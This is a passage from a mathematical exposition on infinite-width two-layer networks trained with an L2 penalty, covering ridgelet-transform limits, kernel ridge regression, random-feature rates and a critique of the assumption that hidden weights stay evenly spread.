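At x = 0 the density is 0.399, so the shrinkage factor is 0.399/0.499 ≈ 0.80. The factor falls to 0.71 at |x| = 1, to one half at |x| ≈ 1.66, where the density equals β, and to 0.04 at |x| = 3. The network output is therefore a cosine whose amplitude shrinks toward zero as |x| grows. Its mean squared error under the Gaussian distribution is 0.056, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero.

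To find the parameter distribution, write q(x) = p(x)/(β + p(x)) for the factor and Q for its Fourier transform. Multiplying q by cos(2πx) moves half of Q to frequency 1 and half to frequency −1. The cut-off at |x| = 10 has no visible effect, since q is below 10⁻²⁰ there. With the formula for even targets from the previous section, the limit is

γ(a, b) = (1/√2) [ Q(a − 1) + Q(a + 1) ] cos(2πb).

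This function has a smooth bump around a = 1 and another around a = −1, each multiplied by a cosine in b. At b = 0, the bumps reach a height of 2.12, fall to half that height 0.14 from their centres, and are surrounded by ripples of at most about 6% of the peak. Between the bumps, at a = 0, the function is practically zero. A region with A = 2 is large enough here because the bound from the proof gives ‖Δ_A‖ below 0.001, while ‖γ‖ is about 0.97.

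A single hidden unit with a = 1 and b = 0 would represent the cosine exactly. The limit instead uses a continuum of units with slightly different frequencies, which agree near x = 0 and cancel at larger |x|. The width of the bumps in a reflects the range of x over which the data can outweigh the penalty. Reducing β extends that range only slowly. The factor is one half at |x| ≈ 3.5 for β = 0.001, and at |x| ≈ 5.1 for β = 10⁻⁶.

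The unshrunk transform R[f] has bumps of height 14.1, and its squared size is 10, compared with 0.95 for the minimiser. Moving the cut-off from 10 to 20 would double both numbers for R[f] but leave the minimiser essentially unchanged. If the target extends far beyond the data, R[f] is therefore a poor guide to the parameters of a network trained with an appreciable penalty.

### A very small penalty and no penalty

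As β tends to zero, the factor p/(β + p) tends to 1 wherever p is positive, and Sonoda and colleagues conclude that the minimiser tends to R[f]. This requires p > 0 at almost every point where f is nonzero. If the inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the limit is the ridgelet transform of the part of f on that interval, even if f extends further.

Letting β → 0 gives a different result from setting β = 0. In the earlier example, two identical units with output weights u and v have to produce the value 1. The penalised objective is (1 − u − v)² + β(u² + v²), which is smallest at u = v = 1/(2 + β). For β = 0.1 both weights are 0.476, and as β → 0 both tend to ½. With β = 0, every pair with u + v = 1 is optimal, including u = 1,000 and v = −999.

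The same thing happens with a continuum of units. If f = S[γ₀] for some γ₀, we can split γ₀ into eigenfunctions of S*S, which are functions that S*S multiplies by a constant μ ≥ 0. The ridge formula multiplies each component by μ/(β + μ). This factor tends to 1 as β → 0 if μ > 0. Null elements have μ = 0, so their factor is exactly 0 for every β > 0. The limit is therefore γ₀ without its null part, which is the solution with the smallest squared size. At β = 0 the objective doesn't depend on the null part, so adding any null element to a minimiser gives another minimiser.

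The factor p/(β + p) has the same form as μ/(β + μ) because SS* multiplies a function by the density in the limit. By reconstruction, S[S*[h]] = S[R[ph]] tends to ph as A grows, so p(x) takes the place of μ.

The conclusion holds if A goes to infinity before β goes to zero, and the order matters. With A fixed, a cosine network can only output functions with no frequencies above A. The target in the example has jumps at ±10, so it is not one of these functions, although such functions can approximate it as closely as desired under the Gaussian distribution. As β → 0 with A fixed, the network output therefore approaches the target, but the squared size of the coefficients grows without bound, whereas R[f] has a finite squared size.

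The null part disappears only because the penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. Sonoda and colleagues also consider the penalty β ∫∫ (γ − γ_init)² da db, which pulls them towards an initial coefficient function γ_init instead. This is a rough model of training that stays close to its starting point. As β → 0, the minimiser tends to the smallest solution plus the null part of γ_init. The minimiser has the same null part as γ_init for every β > 0, because changing it would increase the penalty without improving the fit.

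### Earlier and later forms of the result

In the 2018 preprint, Sonoda and colleagues already had the ridge formula, for any finite measure λ on the hidden weights and any distribution of inputs. Their theorem writes the minimiser as

γ*(a, b) = ∫ f(x) ρ*(x, a, b) dP(x), where (β + S*S) ρ*(x, ·) = σ(a·x − b) for each x.

The preprint calls this a modified ridgelet transform. The function ρ* may depend on x, a and b separately, while in an ordinary ridgelet transform it depends only on a·x − b. The theorem defines ρ* only as the solution of an equation that restates the ridge problem one input at a time, so it doesn't show what the parameter distribution looks like. The measure λ may consist of point masses, so the formula also applies to a finite network with fixed hidden weights, but the preprint doesn't prove any limit as width or sample size grows.

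The 2021 paper describes the earlier minimiser as an abstract projection of R[f] onto a closed subspace. This description doesn't match the January 2019 version of the preprint, which contains the theorem above. It may refer to an earlier version.

The preprint solves the equation in one special case. If λ is the uniform measure on all hidden weights and the inputs are uniform over all of space with density 1, the minimiser is R[f; ρ]/(β + 1). This agrees with the later formula for p = 1, although p = 1 is not a probability density. The result holds only for ρ = σ, which on the real line excludes tanh and ReLU because they are not admissible with themselves. The preprint states it for any admissible ρ, but it cannot hold for all of them, because the minimiser is unique and different choices of ρ give different coefficient functions.

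In the 2026 version of *Ghosts in Neural Networks*, Sonoda and colleagues introduce a norm for coefficient functions that makes it possible to include non-periodic activations. If S* now denotes the adjoint for that norm without the input density, SS* is exactly a constant c times the identity. The smallest penalty for an output h is then β ∫ h² dx / c. Minimising separately at each x, as before, gives the network output cpf/(β + cp), with no error term, and the minimiser is the smallest coefficient function that produces this output. The shrinkage by density therefore also occurs with non-periodic activations. However, the penalty here is not the sum of squared output weights that people use in practice.

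### How the penalty has to grow with width

In an ordinary network with output weights w_j = (C₀/d)c_j, the coefficient on the squared output weights must grow in proportion to the width for β to stay fixed.

Replacing each hidden unit with k copies, each with 1/k of the original output weight, leaves the function unchanged. But if the original output weight was w, the copies together contribute k(w/k)² = w²/k to the sum of squares, instead of w². Unless the coefficient is multiplied by k, the wider network has a smaller penalty for the same function.

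Two other lines of work arrive at the same scaling. In the spline theorem of Heiss and colleagues, the coefficient on the squared output weights is proportional to the number of units. In *μpscaling Small Models*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) initialise larger networks by copying the units of trained small ones in this way. They prove that the small and large networks compute the same function at every training step if the weight decay on the output layer is multiplied by k, with matching changes to the learning rates and to the decay on the other layers. Weight decay, the usual way to apply an L2 penalty during training, shrinks the weights a little at each step.

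If the weight decay penalty α Σ w_j² uses the same α at every width, the effective L2 weight is β_d = αC₀/d, which falls below the theorem's range as the network widens. For m = 1, A = 10 and T = 1, α = 0.001 gives β_d = 0.0002 at width 100 and 0.000002 at width 10,000. To keep β at 0.1, α would have to be 0.5 at width 100 and 50 at width 10,000.

In high dimensions, β_d may still be very large in a network of realistic size. With m = 10 and the same A and T, C₀ is about 10¹³. Even at a width of one million, α = 0.001 corresponds to a β_d of about 10,000. This would shrink the output to almost nothing if the hidden weights were spread evenly over the region.

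Practitioners do not generally scale weight decay in proportion to width either. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) recommends a decay that grows like √d for weight matrices whose dimensions both grow with the width d, and no decay for vector-like parameters, which grow in only one dimension. The output weights of a two-layer network with a single output are vector-like, so they would have no L2 penalty under this rule.

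## Taking width to infinity first, then sample size

Theorem 3.4 of the ridge-regression paper connects γ*, the idealised minimiser of Theorem 3.3, to networks of width d trained on N examples. It states that

lim_{N→∞} lim_{d→∞} ∫ h γ_{N,d} dλ_d = ∫∫ h γ* da db

for every bounded continuous function h on the region of hidden weights. When A is large, γ* is close to R[pf/(β + p)].

### The premises

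The theorem assumes the square loss and noiseless labels y_i = f(x_i). The inputs are independent draws from a distribution P with a bounded density, and f is square-integrable. The activation is bounded, periodic, continuous almost everywhere and admissible with itself. The hidden weights stay in the region |a_i| ≤ A for a fixed A. The L2 weights β_d tend to some β > 0, and the hidden-weight distributions λ_d converge weakly to the uniform distribution on that region.

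The last premise is the hardest to satisfy, because training may move the hidden weights anywhere in the region. It holds with probability one if we draw the hidden weights independently and uniformly and then freeze them. Sonoda and colleagues explicitly include such networks.

Periodicity and admissibility matter only for Theorem 3.3, which identifies γ* as a ridgelet transform of pf/(β + p). The proof of the two limits doesn't need them, so both limits still exist for a tanh network with hidden weights in a bounded box, but the explicit formula for γ* doesn't apply.

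Weak convergence here means that if we add up the effective output weights of the units in any box inside the region, the total tends to the integral of γ* over that box as d and then N grow.

### A fixed training set

Finding the minimiser for N examples reduces to solving for N numbers, whatever the width. The condition for a minimum is βγ = S*[f − S[γ]], as in the previous section, but with the empirical measure P_N in place of P. The adjoint S* then averages over the training inputs. Writing g = S[γ] for the network output, we get

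γ(a, b) = Σ_i α_i σ(a·x_i − b), with α_i = (y_i − g(x_i))/(Nβ).

So every training example contributes one term, with a coefficient proportional to its residual. Integrating γ against σ(a·x − b) gives the output

g(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), with k(x, x′) = ∫ σ(a·x − b) σ(a·x′ − b) dλ(a, b).

The function k is the kernel of the network. Let K be the N × N matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j), and I the identity matrix. Evaluating g at the training inputs gives y − Kα = Nβα, and therefore

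α = (K + NβI)⁻¹ y.

The formula holds for every hidden-weight distribution λ, so the width matters only through K and β_d. For a network of width d, each entry of the kernel matrix K_d is a sum over units,

(C₀/d) Σ_j σ(a_j·x_i − b_j) σ(a_j·x_l − b_j).

As λ_d approaches the uniform distribution, these sums converge to the corresponding integrals. This holds even if σ has jumps, because for a given input the jumps occupy a set of zero volume in the region of hidden weights. The matrix K_d therefore converges to K, and its coefficients α_d converge to α. If M is the largest value of |σ|, the coefficient functions at width d and at infinite width differ by at most M Σ_i |α_{d,i} − α_i| at any (a, b). This bound also tends to zero, which proves the inner limit.

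Sonoda and colleagues take a longer route in their Lemma 3.6. They insert the infinite-width minimiser G into the ridge equation for width d and show that the error, a combination of sums over up to three units at a time, tends to zero. This gives mean-square convergence of the coefficients at the d hidden-weight positions, whereas the kernel formula gives uniform convergence. (Their proof also prints G = β⁻¹(G − S*S[G]) where it needs β⁻¹(S*[f] − S*S[G]).)

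For a fixed training set, the infinite-width limit γ is itself a ridgelet transform. The function σ(a·x_i − b) is the transform of a unit point mass at x_i, so γ is the transform of a sum of point masses at the training inputs, each scaled by α_i. As the sample size N grows, this sum converges to the density p(f − g)/β.

### The link to kernel ridge regression

*Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2016) gives the standard formula for kernel ridge regression, which fits a function using only a kernel and the training data. The prediction is Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), with the same α as above. The trained network therefore computes exactly the kernel ridge regression function at any width.

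Sonoda and colleagues conclude that kernel ridge regression cannot deal with their problem, because it misses the supposed null component of the minimiser. The argument in the previous section rules out that component at any width and sample size. To get the coefficient function from kernel ridge regression, we only need to replace k(x, x_i) with σ(a·x_i − b) and keep the same α.

The remark's second kernel is defined on pairs of hidden weights. The minimiser always belongs to this kernel's function space, contrary to the remark's claim that it may lie outside. The space consists of the functions ∫ h(x) σ(a·x − b) dP(x) with h square-integrable under P, and the minimiser has this form with h = (f − g)/β.

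However, k alone does not determine the parameter distribution. The activations √2 cos(2πt) and √2 sin(2πt) give the same kernel under uniform hidden weights, and hence the same α and the same function, but their coefficient functions differ by a quarter-period shift in b.

### A cosine network with eight examples

For the cosine network with |a| ≤ A, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = sin(2πA(x − x′)) / (π(x − x′)).

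It equals 2A at x = x′ and zero when the two inputs are a nonzero multiple of 1/(2A) apart.

Let A = 2 and β = 0.1, and let f be 1 between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Suppose there are eight inputs, spaced ¼ apart from −⅞ to ⅞ rather than drawn at random. Then K is 4 times the identity, every α_i is 1/(4 + 0.8), and the output at each training input is 4/4.8, or about 0.83. This agrees with the limit p/(β + p) for the uniform density p = ½. At x = 0, halfway between two inputs, the output is 0.77.

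With four inputs spaced ½ apart, from −¾ to ¾, K is still 4 times the identity. The output rises to 0.91 at the training inputs but is exactly zero halfway between neighbours. This network therefore needs about 2A examples per unit length, or about (2A)^m per unit volume in m dimensions, before its output looks like the limit.

For this reason A has to go to infinity after N. If we fix the training set and let A grow, K becomes nearly 2A times the identity. The network then fits each example with a narrow spike and outputs almost nothing elsewhere. The squared size of γ is roughly Σ_i y_i² · 2A/(2A + Nβ)², which tends to zero, so the parameter distribution vanishes instead of approaching R[pf/(β + p)].

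### Growing the sample

The outer limit follows from Lemma 3.1, which compares the minimiser γ_N for N examples with the population minimiser γ* under the same λ. Let e = f − S[γ*] be the residual of the population minimiser, and let S*_N be the adjoint for the empirical measure. Subtracting the two ridge equations gives

(β + S*_N S)(γ_N − γ*) = S*_N[e] − S*[e].

The inverse of β + S*_N S contributes a factor of at most 1/β, so

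‖γ_N − γ*‖ ≤ (1/β) ‖S*_N[e] − S*[e]‖.

Now S*_N[e] is the average of the N functions e(x_i) σ(a·x_i − b). These are independent random elements of a Hilbert space, the space of square-integrable functions of (a, b), and each has mean S*[e]. The law of large numbers holds in such spaces, so the right-hand side tends to zero with probability one. (The published bound has separate terms for f and for the network output, which combine into the residual.)

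The variance of an average also gives a rate. Writing E for the expectation over training sets,

E ‖γ_N − γ*‖² ≤ C₀M² ∫ e² dP / (β²N) ≤ C₀M² ∫ f² dP / (β²N).

The second inequality holds because the minimiser cannot do worse than a network with all coefficients zero.

In the Gaussian-input example of the previous section, with A = 2 and β = 0.1, C₀ is 4 and the residual has mean square 0.056. The average of σ² is 1 and can replace M² in the bound, which is then about 22/N. The squared norm of γ* is 0.95, so about 2,400 examples guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 10% of the norm of γ*. The guarantee is weak in high dimensions because C₀ = (2A)^m T grows exponentially with m.

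The output weights need not be exactly optimal either. If the objective is within ε of its minimum for the given hidden weights, the coefficient function is within √(ε/β) of the minimiser. The square root arises because the objective is quadratic near its minimum. Sonoda and colleagues incorrectly state that the distance is of order ε.

### Exchanging the limits at fixed β

The error bound depends on λ only through its total mass C₀, which is the same at every width. For hidden weights chosen independently of the data, the bound in N is therefore uniform in d, and the limits can be exchanged.

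Let X(N, d) be the integral ∫ h γ_{N,d} dλ_d for a fixed test function h, and let X(∞, d) be its value for the population risk. The root-mean-square difference between the two is at most C/√N, where C is the same for all large d. For each fixed N, X(N, d) converges as d grows. Because the bound is uniform in d, X(∞, d) also converges, to the same limit as in the theorem. So X(N, d) approaches that limit in mean square whenever both d and N go to infinity, whether d equals N, N² or log N.

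There is a similar bound in the other direction if we draw the units uniformly at random. Subtracting the two equations for α gives

(K_d + NβI)(α_d − α) = (K − K_d)α.

The right-hand side is the error from estimating the infinite-width output with d random units. The outputs at the training inputs therefore differ in mean square by at most C₀M² ‖γ_N‖²/d, on average over the random units. In the Gaussian-input example with a large sample, the root-mean-square difference is therefore below 0.03 at width 10,000.

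The argument doesn't apply directly to hidden weights trained on the same examples. In that case λ_d depends on the sample, so the residual e does too, and the N terms in the average are no longer independent. The order of limits in Theorem 3.4 avoids this problem because the width limit replaces λ_d with the uniform distribution before the sample grows. Reversing the order would require a bound that holds for all hidden-weight distributions at once.

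### Label noise

Suppose that y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i, where the ε_i are independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero and variance τ². Since α is linear in y, the noise simply adds a term to the coefficient function. Its expected squared size is

τ² Tr( K (K + NβI)⁻² ) ≤ τ² C₀M² / (β²N),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. At fixed β the noise therefore changes the inner limit, since the infinite-width network partly fits it, but it disappears as N grows. The theorem doesn't need noiseless labels.

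Noise slows convergence. In the Gaussian-input example, a noise variance of 0.5 raises the residual term in the bound from 0.056 to 0.556, so getting the same guarantee takes about ten times as many examples.

Systematic label errors remain however large the sample is. If the labels come from a teacher network that has reached the limit, the target is pf/(β + p) instead of f. A student trained with the same β then outputs f multiplied by (p/(β + p))², so it is worse than its teacher. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) is about students that outperform weaker teachers, which cannot happen in this limit with any fixed β.

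### Letting β go to zero

All of these bounds contain 1/β, and the order of the limits can matter if β can approach zero. For an infinitely wide network with a fixed training set and invertible K, α tends to K⁻¹y as β → 0. In this limit, the network fits every label exactly with the smallest possible coefficient function.

Suppose first that there is no noise and that f = S[γ₀] for some γ₀ of finite squared size. The interpolating γ is then the projection of the smallest solution onto the span of the N functions σ(a·x_i − b). As N grows, this projection converges to the smallest solution. Taking N → ∞ before β → 0, instead of after, gives the same limit.

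With noise, the result depends on whether β → 0 or N → ∞ is taken first. If β goes to zero first, interpolating the noise adds τ² Tr K⁻¹ to the expected squared size of the coefficients. This is at least τ²N/k(x, x), so the coefficients grow without bound as N → ∞. In the cosine network with A = 2, the lower bound is τ²N/4, or 25 for τ² = 0.1 and N = 1,000. If N goes to infinity first, the noise averages out before β shrinks, and the limit is again the smallest solution.

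Between these extremes, β can shrink as N grows, and the bound still tends to zero if β√N → ∞. Statisticians usually let β shrink because a fixed β leaves a bias that remains however large N becomes.

### How many random features are enough

The best-developed theory of such networks concerns random-feature ridge regression, which draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output weights. The usual convention there is C₀ = 1, which makes λ a probability distribution. An L2 weight of β in the convention used so far becomes β/C₀ in this one.

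Earlier work by Rahimi and Recht suggested that d has to be of order N for the excess population risk to be of order 1/√N. Rudi and Rosasco prove that with β = N^(−1/2), about √N log N features are enough, even with noisy labels. The 1/√N rate matches that of kernel ridge regression and is the best possible in the worst case. They assume that some γ of finite squared size attains the lowest population risk, and that the units are bounded and continuous. The cosine meets the condition on units, but the periodic ReLU doesn't because it has a jump.

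The width bound above suggests where √N comes from. If ‖γ_N‖ stays bounded, using d random units instead of infinitely many changes the outputs by a mean-square amount of order 1/d, which is 1/√N when d = √N. Ignoring logarithms, random features then need time of order N² and memory of order N√N, compared with N³ and N² for kernel ridge regression.

Smoother targets allow a faster rate. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue of the kernel, viewed as an operator on functions of x, decays like i^(−s). Let r measure the smoothness of the target, with r = ½ as the basic case and larger r meaning smoother. For r between ½ and 1, Rudi and Rosasco show that N^((s+2r−1)/(2rs+1)) features suffice, up to a logarithm. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, find that the smallest sufficient number is N^(1−s/(2rs+1)).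 With s = 2, r = ¾ and a million examples, these are about 5,600 and 1,000 features, ignoring constants and logarithms. In both cases the excess risk falls like N^(−3/4). The second proof assumes a form of concentration for the kernel's eigenfunctions that does not hold for many nonlinear networks, but its predictions closely match simulations on images of clothing.

Choosing the units based on the data further reduces the number needed. *On the Generalization Properties of Learning the Random Feature Models* (2025) shows that on the order of 1/β units, times a logarithm, are enough with ordinary sampling. Sampling by leverage scores, which measure how much each possible unit matters for the data, reduces this to roughly the effective dimension, Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + β), where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of the kernel. This sampling changes the distribution of the hidden weights, so Rudi and Rosasco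 rescale each unit to preserve the kernel. If we count the rescaling as part of the output weight, the limit of the signed measure ν is also unchanged, even though λ is different.

These rates require a β that depends on the unknown s and r. *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features* (2026) proposes an early-stopping rule for choosing β, with a guarantee on the resulting rate. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) addresses the misspecified case, where no γ of finite squared size represents the target. The truncated cosine from the previous section is an example of this for any finite A.

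### The error peak at d = N

If β is nearly zero, networks with about as many units as examples can predict very badly. The simplest case has one unit and one example. Without a penalty, fitting the label y exactly requires a coefficient of y/σ(z), where z is the unit's input, and this is very large if σ(z) is near zero. A penalty caps the coefficient's magnitude at |y|/(2√β). With a thousand units, σ(z) is almost certainly well away from zero for some of them, so no large coefficient is needed.

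Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculate the test error when d, N and the input dimension m all grow in proportion. They draw inputs and hidden weights uniformly from spheres. As their regularisation parameter tends to zero, the error at d = N diverges, even without label noise. Beyond this point it falls as the width increases. More regularisation makes the peak smaller, and with the best amount of regularisation at each width it disappears.

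This doesn't contradict the exchange of limits at fixed β, because their parameter is scaled differently. Their penalty is (dλ/m) Σ_j w_j², where λ now stands for their regularisation parameter and w_j for the output weights, so β = λ/m in the notation used here. A fixed λ therefore makes β shrink like 1/N. Nβ then stays bounded, so the error bounds no longer tend to zero. In their simulations with m = 100 and λ = 0.001, β is 0.00001. If m and β are fixed instead, letting d and N grow in proportion gives the same limit as any other order.

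Mei and Montanari take λ → 0 only after the other limits. They conjecture, but do not prove, that reversing this order gives the same error. They also find that if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the lowest error occurs as λ → 0 in networks much wider than N. This is partly because, in high dimensions, the nonlinear part of the activation adds roughly a constant multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix K, which has the same effect as a larger Nβ.

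In this regime the network learns only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts like label noise. Mei and Montanari note that even letting d/m go to infinity afterwards does not let the network fit nonlinear functions. They attribute this to the width, but the earlier results they cite show that the sample size imposes the same limit, since even kernel ridge regression cannot learn the nonlinear part when N is proportional to m.

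The width needed to match kernel ridge regression also changes in high dimensions. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, show that, for any δ > 0, random features do worse than kernel ridge regression when the width d is at most N^(1−δ), where N is the sample size, and reach the same error once d is at least N^(1+δ). This is far more than the √N in Rudi and Rosasco's result, which keeps the learning problem fixed as N grows, while here the problem's dimension grows too.

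Defilippis and colleagues give a formula for the network's error at finite d and N that includes these regimes. The formula is typically accurate to within a relative error of order 1/√d + 1/√N. At d = N, the predicted network error grows like 1/√(Nβ) as β → 0. The formula also shows how the order of the limits matters when Nβ is held constant. If d goes to infinity at fixed N, the network's error is that of kernel ridge regression and still depends on the penalty. If N goes to infinity at fixed d, the network's error is that of the best network with the given units, and the penalty has no effect.

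*High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (2025) derives training and test errors in the proportional regime when the examples do not all have the same distribution. Many calculations replace the random features with Gaussian variables that have matching statistics, and Mei and Montanari show that this gives the right test error in their setting. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) reports that the replacement can fail under quadratic scaling and proposes a correction. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) compares models whose data and weights are Gaussian with models that draw both from a sphere. Neither kind of model has hidden weights distributed uniformly over a box.

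Most of these results concern predictions, but some also describe the size of the parameters. Mei and Montanari give the limit of the sum of squared output weights in the proportional regime. *The φ Curve* (2025) derives similar formulas for finite d and N and plots the test error against this norm instead of the width. The second descent then disappears, although a transition between d < N and d > N remains. But the norm measures only the total size of γ, and many different parameter distributions have the same norm.

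## Must the hidden weights stay evenly spread?

The limit theorem assumes that the hidden weights become evenly spread over the region |a_i| ≤ A as the width d grows. Networks whose hidden weights are drawn evenly and then frozen satisfy this assumption. Networks that minimise the regularised training risk over all their parameters almost always violate it, as can be proved with little more than the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Sonoda and colleagues call the assumption (Assumption 3.2 of their paper) "very mild". They present the theorem as a result about networks that minimise over all parameters, and add that it also covers networks whose hidden weights are not optimised.

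### When the premise holds

The premise holds if the hidden weights are drawn evenly and then frozen, but it also holds if they form an evenly spaced grid that becomes finer as d grows.

Training may also move the hidden weights a little. If each unit moves by at most δ and the test function h is L-Lipschitz, then ∫ h dλ_d changes by at most C₀Lδ, where C₀ is the total mass of λ_d. The premise therefore still holds after training if δ tends to zero as the width grows, as it does in the lazy regime. Sonoda and colleagues report that the hidden weights hardly moved in their experiments.

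The starting distribution also has to be uniform on the right region. With Gaussian initial weights, which are common in practice, λ_d still has a limit as d and then N go to infinity, given by the kernel formula of the previous section. But the kernel k comes from the Gaussian distribution, and the limiting coefficient function is no longer the ridgelet transform of pf/(β + p).

### A bound that holds λ fixed

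The paper's defence of the premise is Lemma 3.5. The idea is that an L2 penalty makes it expensive to concentrate the coefficients on a small set, so the minimiser has to spread out. If γ has total absolute mass ∫ |γ| dλ > C, and s is the λ-measure of the set where γ is nonzero, the lemma gives the bound

(∫ γ² dλ)^½ > C/s.

This is false for small s. Let γ equal 1 on a set of measure ¼ and 0 elsewhere. Its total absolute mass is ¼ and its norm is ½, but with C just below ¼ the lemma would require a norm of almost 1. The proof in the appendix applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and loses a square root. The correct inequality is

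∫ |γ| dλ ≤ √s (∫ γ² dλ)^½,

so the lower bound on the norm is C/√s.

The corrected bound still tends to infinity as s tends to zero, so the error would not matter if the rest of the argument were sound. For example, let λ be uniform, and let γ be 1/ε in a box of volume ε and zero outside it. The total absolute mass is 1 for every ε, but the squared size is 1/ε, which grows without bound as the box shrinks.

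But the lemma takes λ as given, and in the full training problem λ is free. If all d units are at a single position and each has coefficient c_j = 1/C₀, then λ_d is C₀ times a Dirac measure and the total absolute mass of γ is again 1. The squared size is C₀ · (1/C₀)² = 1/C₀, which does not depend on the width, because the single position has λ-measure C₀ even though its volume is zero. The squared size is the same when λ is uniform and the coefficient function equals 1/C₀ on the whole region.

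So the L2 penalty prevents γ from concentrating relative to λ, but it doesn't stop λ and γ from concentrating together. Since the premise is about λ, the lemma doesn't support it.

### The best hidden-weight distribution for a given function

To find out what the penalty does prefer, fix the parameter distribution ν = γλ, and with it the network function. We can still choose how to split ν into positions and coefficients. Write ‖ν‖ for the total variation norm, ∫ |γ| dλ. For every λ of total mass C₀, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

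‖ν‖² = (∫ |γ| dλ)² ≤ C₀ ∫ γ² dλ.

The penalty is therefore at least β‖ν‖²/C₀. Equality holds exactly when |γ| is constant wherever λ has mass, that is, when λ = C₀|ν|/‖ν‖. The penalty is smallest when hidden units are distributed in proportion to the absolute output weight needed at each position, so that all units have output weights of the same size.

The tent network from the first section has output weights 1, −2 and 1. With mass 1 at each position, C₀ is 3 and the squared size of the coefficients is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Changing the masses to ¾, 3/2 and ¾ makes the coefficients 4/3, −4/3 and 4/3 and leaves the function the same. Since ‖ν‖ = 4, the squared size falls to ‖ν‖²/C₀ = 16/3.

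Minimising over λ first thus turns the joint problem into a problem about ν alone, which is to minimise

∫ | f(x) − ∫ σ(a·x − b) dν(a, b) |² dP(x) + (β/C₀) ‖ν‖².

For training on N examples, P_N replaces P. The penalty on squared coefficients has become a penalty on total variation. Wang, Mousavi-Hosseini and Chizat (2024) use the same identity for two-layer networks in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Signed Measures via a Bilevel Approach* and trace it to the literature on learning combinations of kernels. They also show that squaring the norm does not change the set of solutions obtained as the penalty strength varies. A minimiser ν of the squared problem also minimises the risk plus α‖ν‖, with α = 2β‖ν‖/C₀.

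The paper's networks have d units of equal mass C₀/d, so they cannot realise every λ exactly. Their penalty in terms of the effective output weights w_j is (βd/C₀) Σ_j w_j², which by the same inequality is at least (β/C₀)(Σ_j |w_j|)². The bound becomes tight as the width grows, because a position that needs a large share of the mass can hold many identical units. At width 400, the tent would have 100, 200 and 100 units at its three positions, each with an output weight of absolute value 0.01.

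The cost of a poor λ has a simple formula, which appears in Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2025), in *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks*. Let μ be λ/C₀ and let μ̄ be |ν|/‖ν‖, both probability distributions. Then

∫ γ² dλ = (‖ν‖²/C₀)(1 + χ²), where χ² = ∫ (dμ̄/dμ − 1)² dμ.

The quantity χ² is a standard measure of how far μ̄ is from μ. It is ⅛ for the tent with equal masses, and infinite if ν has a point mass where λ has none.

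Barboni and colleagues apply the formula to a target that is the output of a network with parameter distribution ν. They use the same L2 penalty, let its strength tend to zero, and keep the output weights at their optimum while the hidden weights train. In this limit the hidden-weight distribution converges to μ̄, not to the uniform distribution. Their result assumes that only one ν can produce the target. For tanh, the region of hidden weights must therefore exclude opposite pairs, because units with opposite hidden weights cancel. Their statement that every non-polynomial activation satisfies the assumption when the inputs cover the whole space is too broad.

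### Even spreading is almost never optimal

Suppose λ is uniform and γ is its ridge solution. Then λ can be optimal only if |γ| is constant over the whole region. By the ridge equation for a fixed training set, γ is a weighted sum of the functions σ(a·x_i − b), one for each training example, so γ is continuous if σ is. Admissibility requires σ to have mean zero, so γ averages to zero over b for every a. A continuous function with average zero must vanish somewhere, so |γ| can be constant only if γ is zero everywhere.

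So some other λ gives a strictly lower objective unless the best network is the zero function. Wide enough networks can get arbitrarily close to this lower value. A sequence of networks whose hidden weights become uniform cannot get this close, because in the limit its objective is at least the ridge optimum for uniform λ. Global minimisers of the training objective therefore violate Assumption 3.2 for every continuous admissible activation and every training set, except in the trivial case where the labels are uncorrelated with every unit in the region. The same argument applies to the population risk.

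Continuity matters only slightly here. With a single training example and a square-wave activation that takes only the values 1 and −1, all positions are equally good, so uniform λ is optimal. The periodic ReLU also jumps, but it is not an exception if the training inputs are distinct. For |γ| to be constant, γ would have to be flat between its jumps, whereas each training example with a nonzero residual puts a kink in it.

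The uniform distribution is not a local optimum in the space of measures. Wang and colleagues prove that the objective, once minimised over the coefficients, is a convex function of λ, so moving a small fraction of the mass towards a better distribution immediately lowers the objective. For the square loss, their formula shows that adding a small mass at (a, b) lowers the objective at the rate βγ(a, b)² per unit of mass, in the notation used here, where the ridge equation defines γ even at positions without units. At the optimum, all the mass must lie where |γ| is largest, and by convexity any λ with this property is optimal.

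The ridgelet transform therefore indicates how the hidden weights should depart from an even spread, which is a different role from the one in the theorem. For large A and evenly spread units, γ is close to R[pf/(β + p)] in the population problem, and the peaks of its absolute value mark the positions where extra units would help most.

### At most N positions

Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, shows that with N training examples, the total variation problem also has a minimiser that is a sum of at most N point masses. He assumes that the hidden weights lie in a compact set and that each unit's output is continuous in them.

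The training risk depends only on the network's outputs at the N training inputs, which form a vector in N-dimensional space. A single unit with output weight 1 or −1 gives one such vector, and networks of total variation at most 1 can produce exactly the weighted averages of these single-unit vectors. By Carathéodory's theorem, any such average needs at most N + 1 of them. An optimal network produces its output vector with the least possible total variation, so after rescaling, this vector lies on the boundary of the set of averages, where N single-unit vectors are enough.

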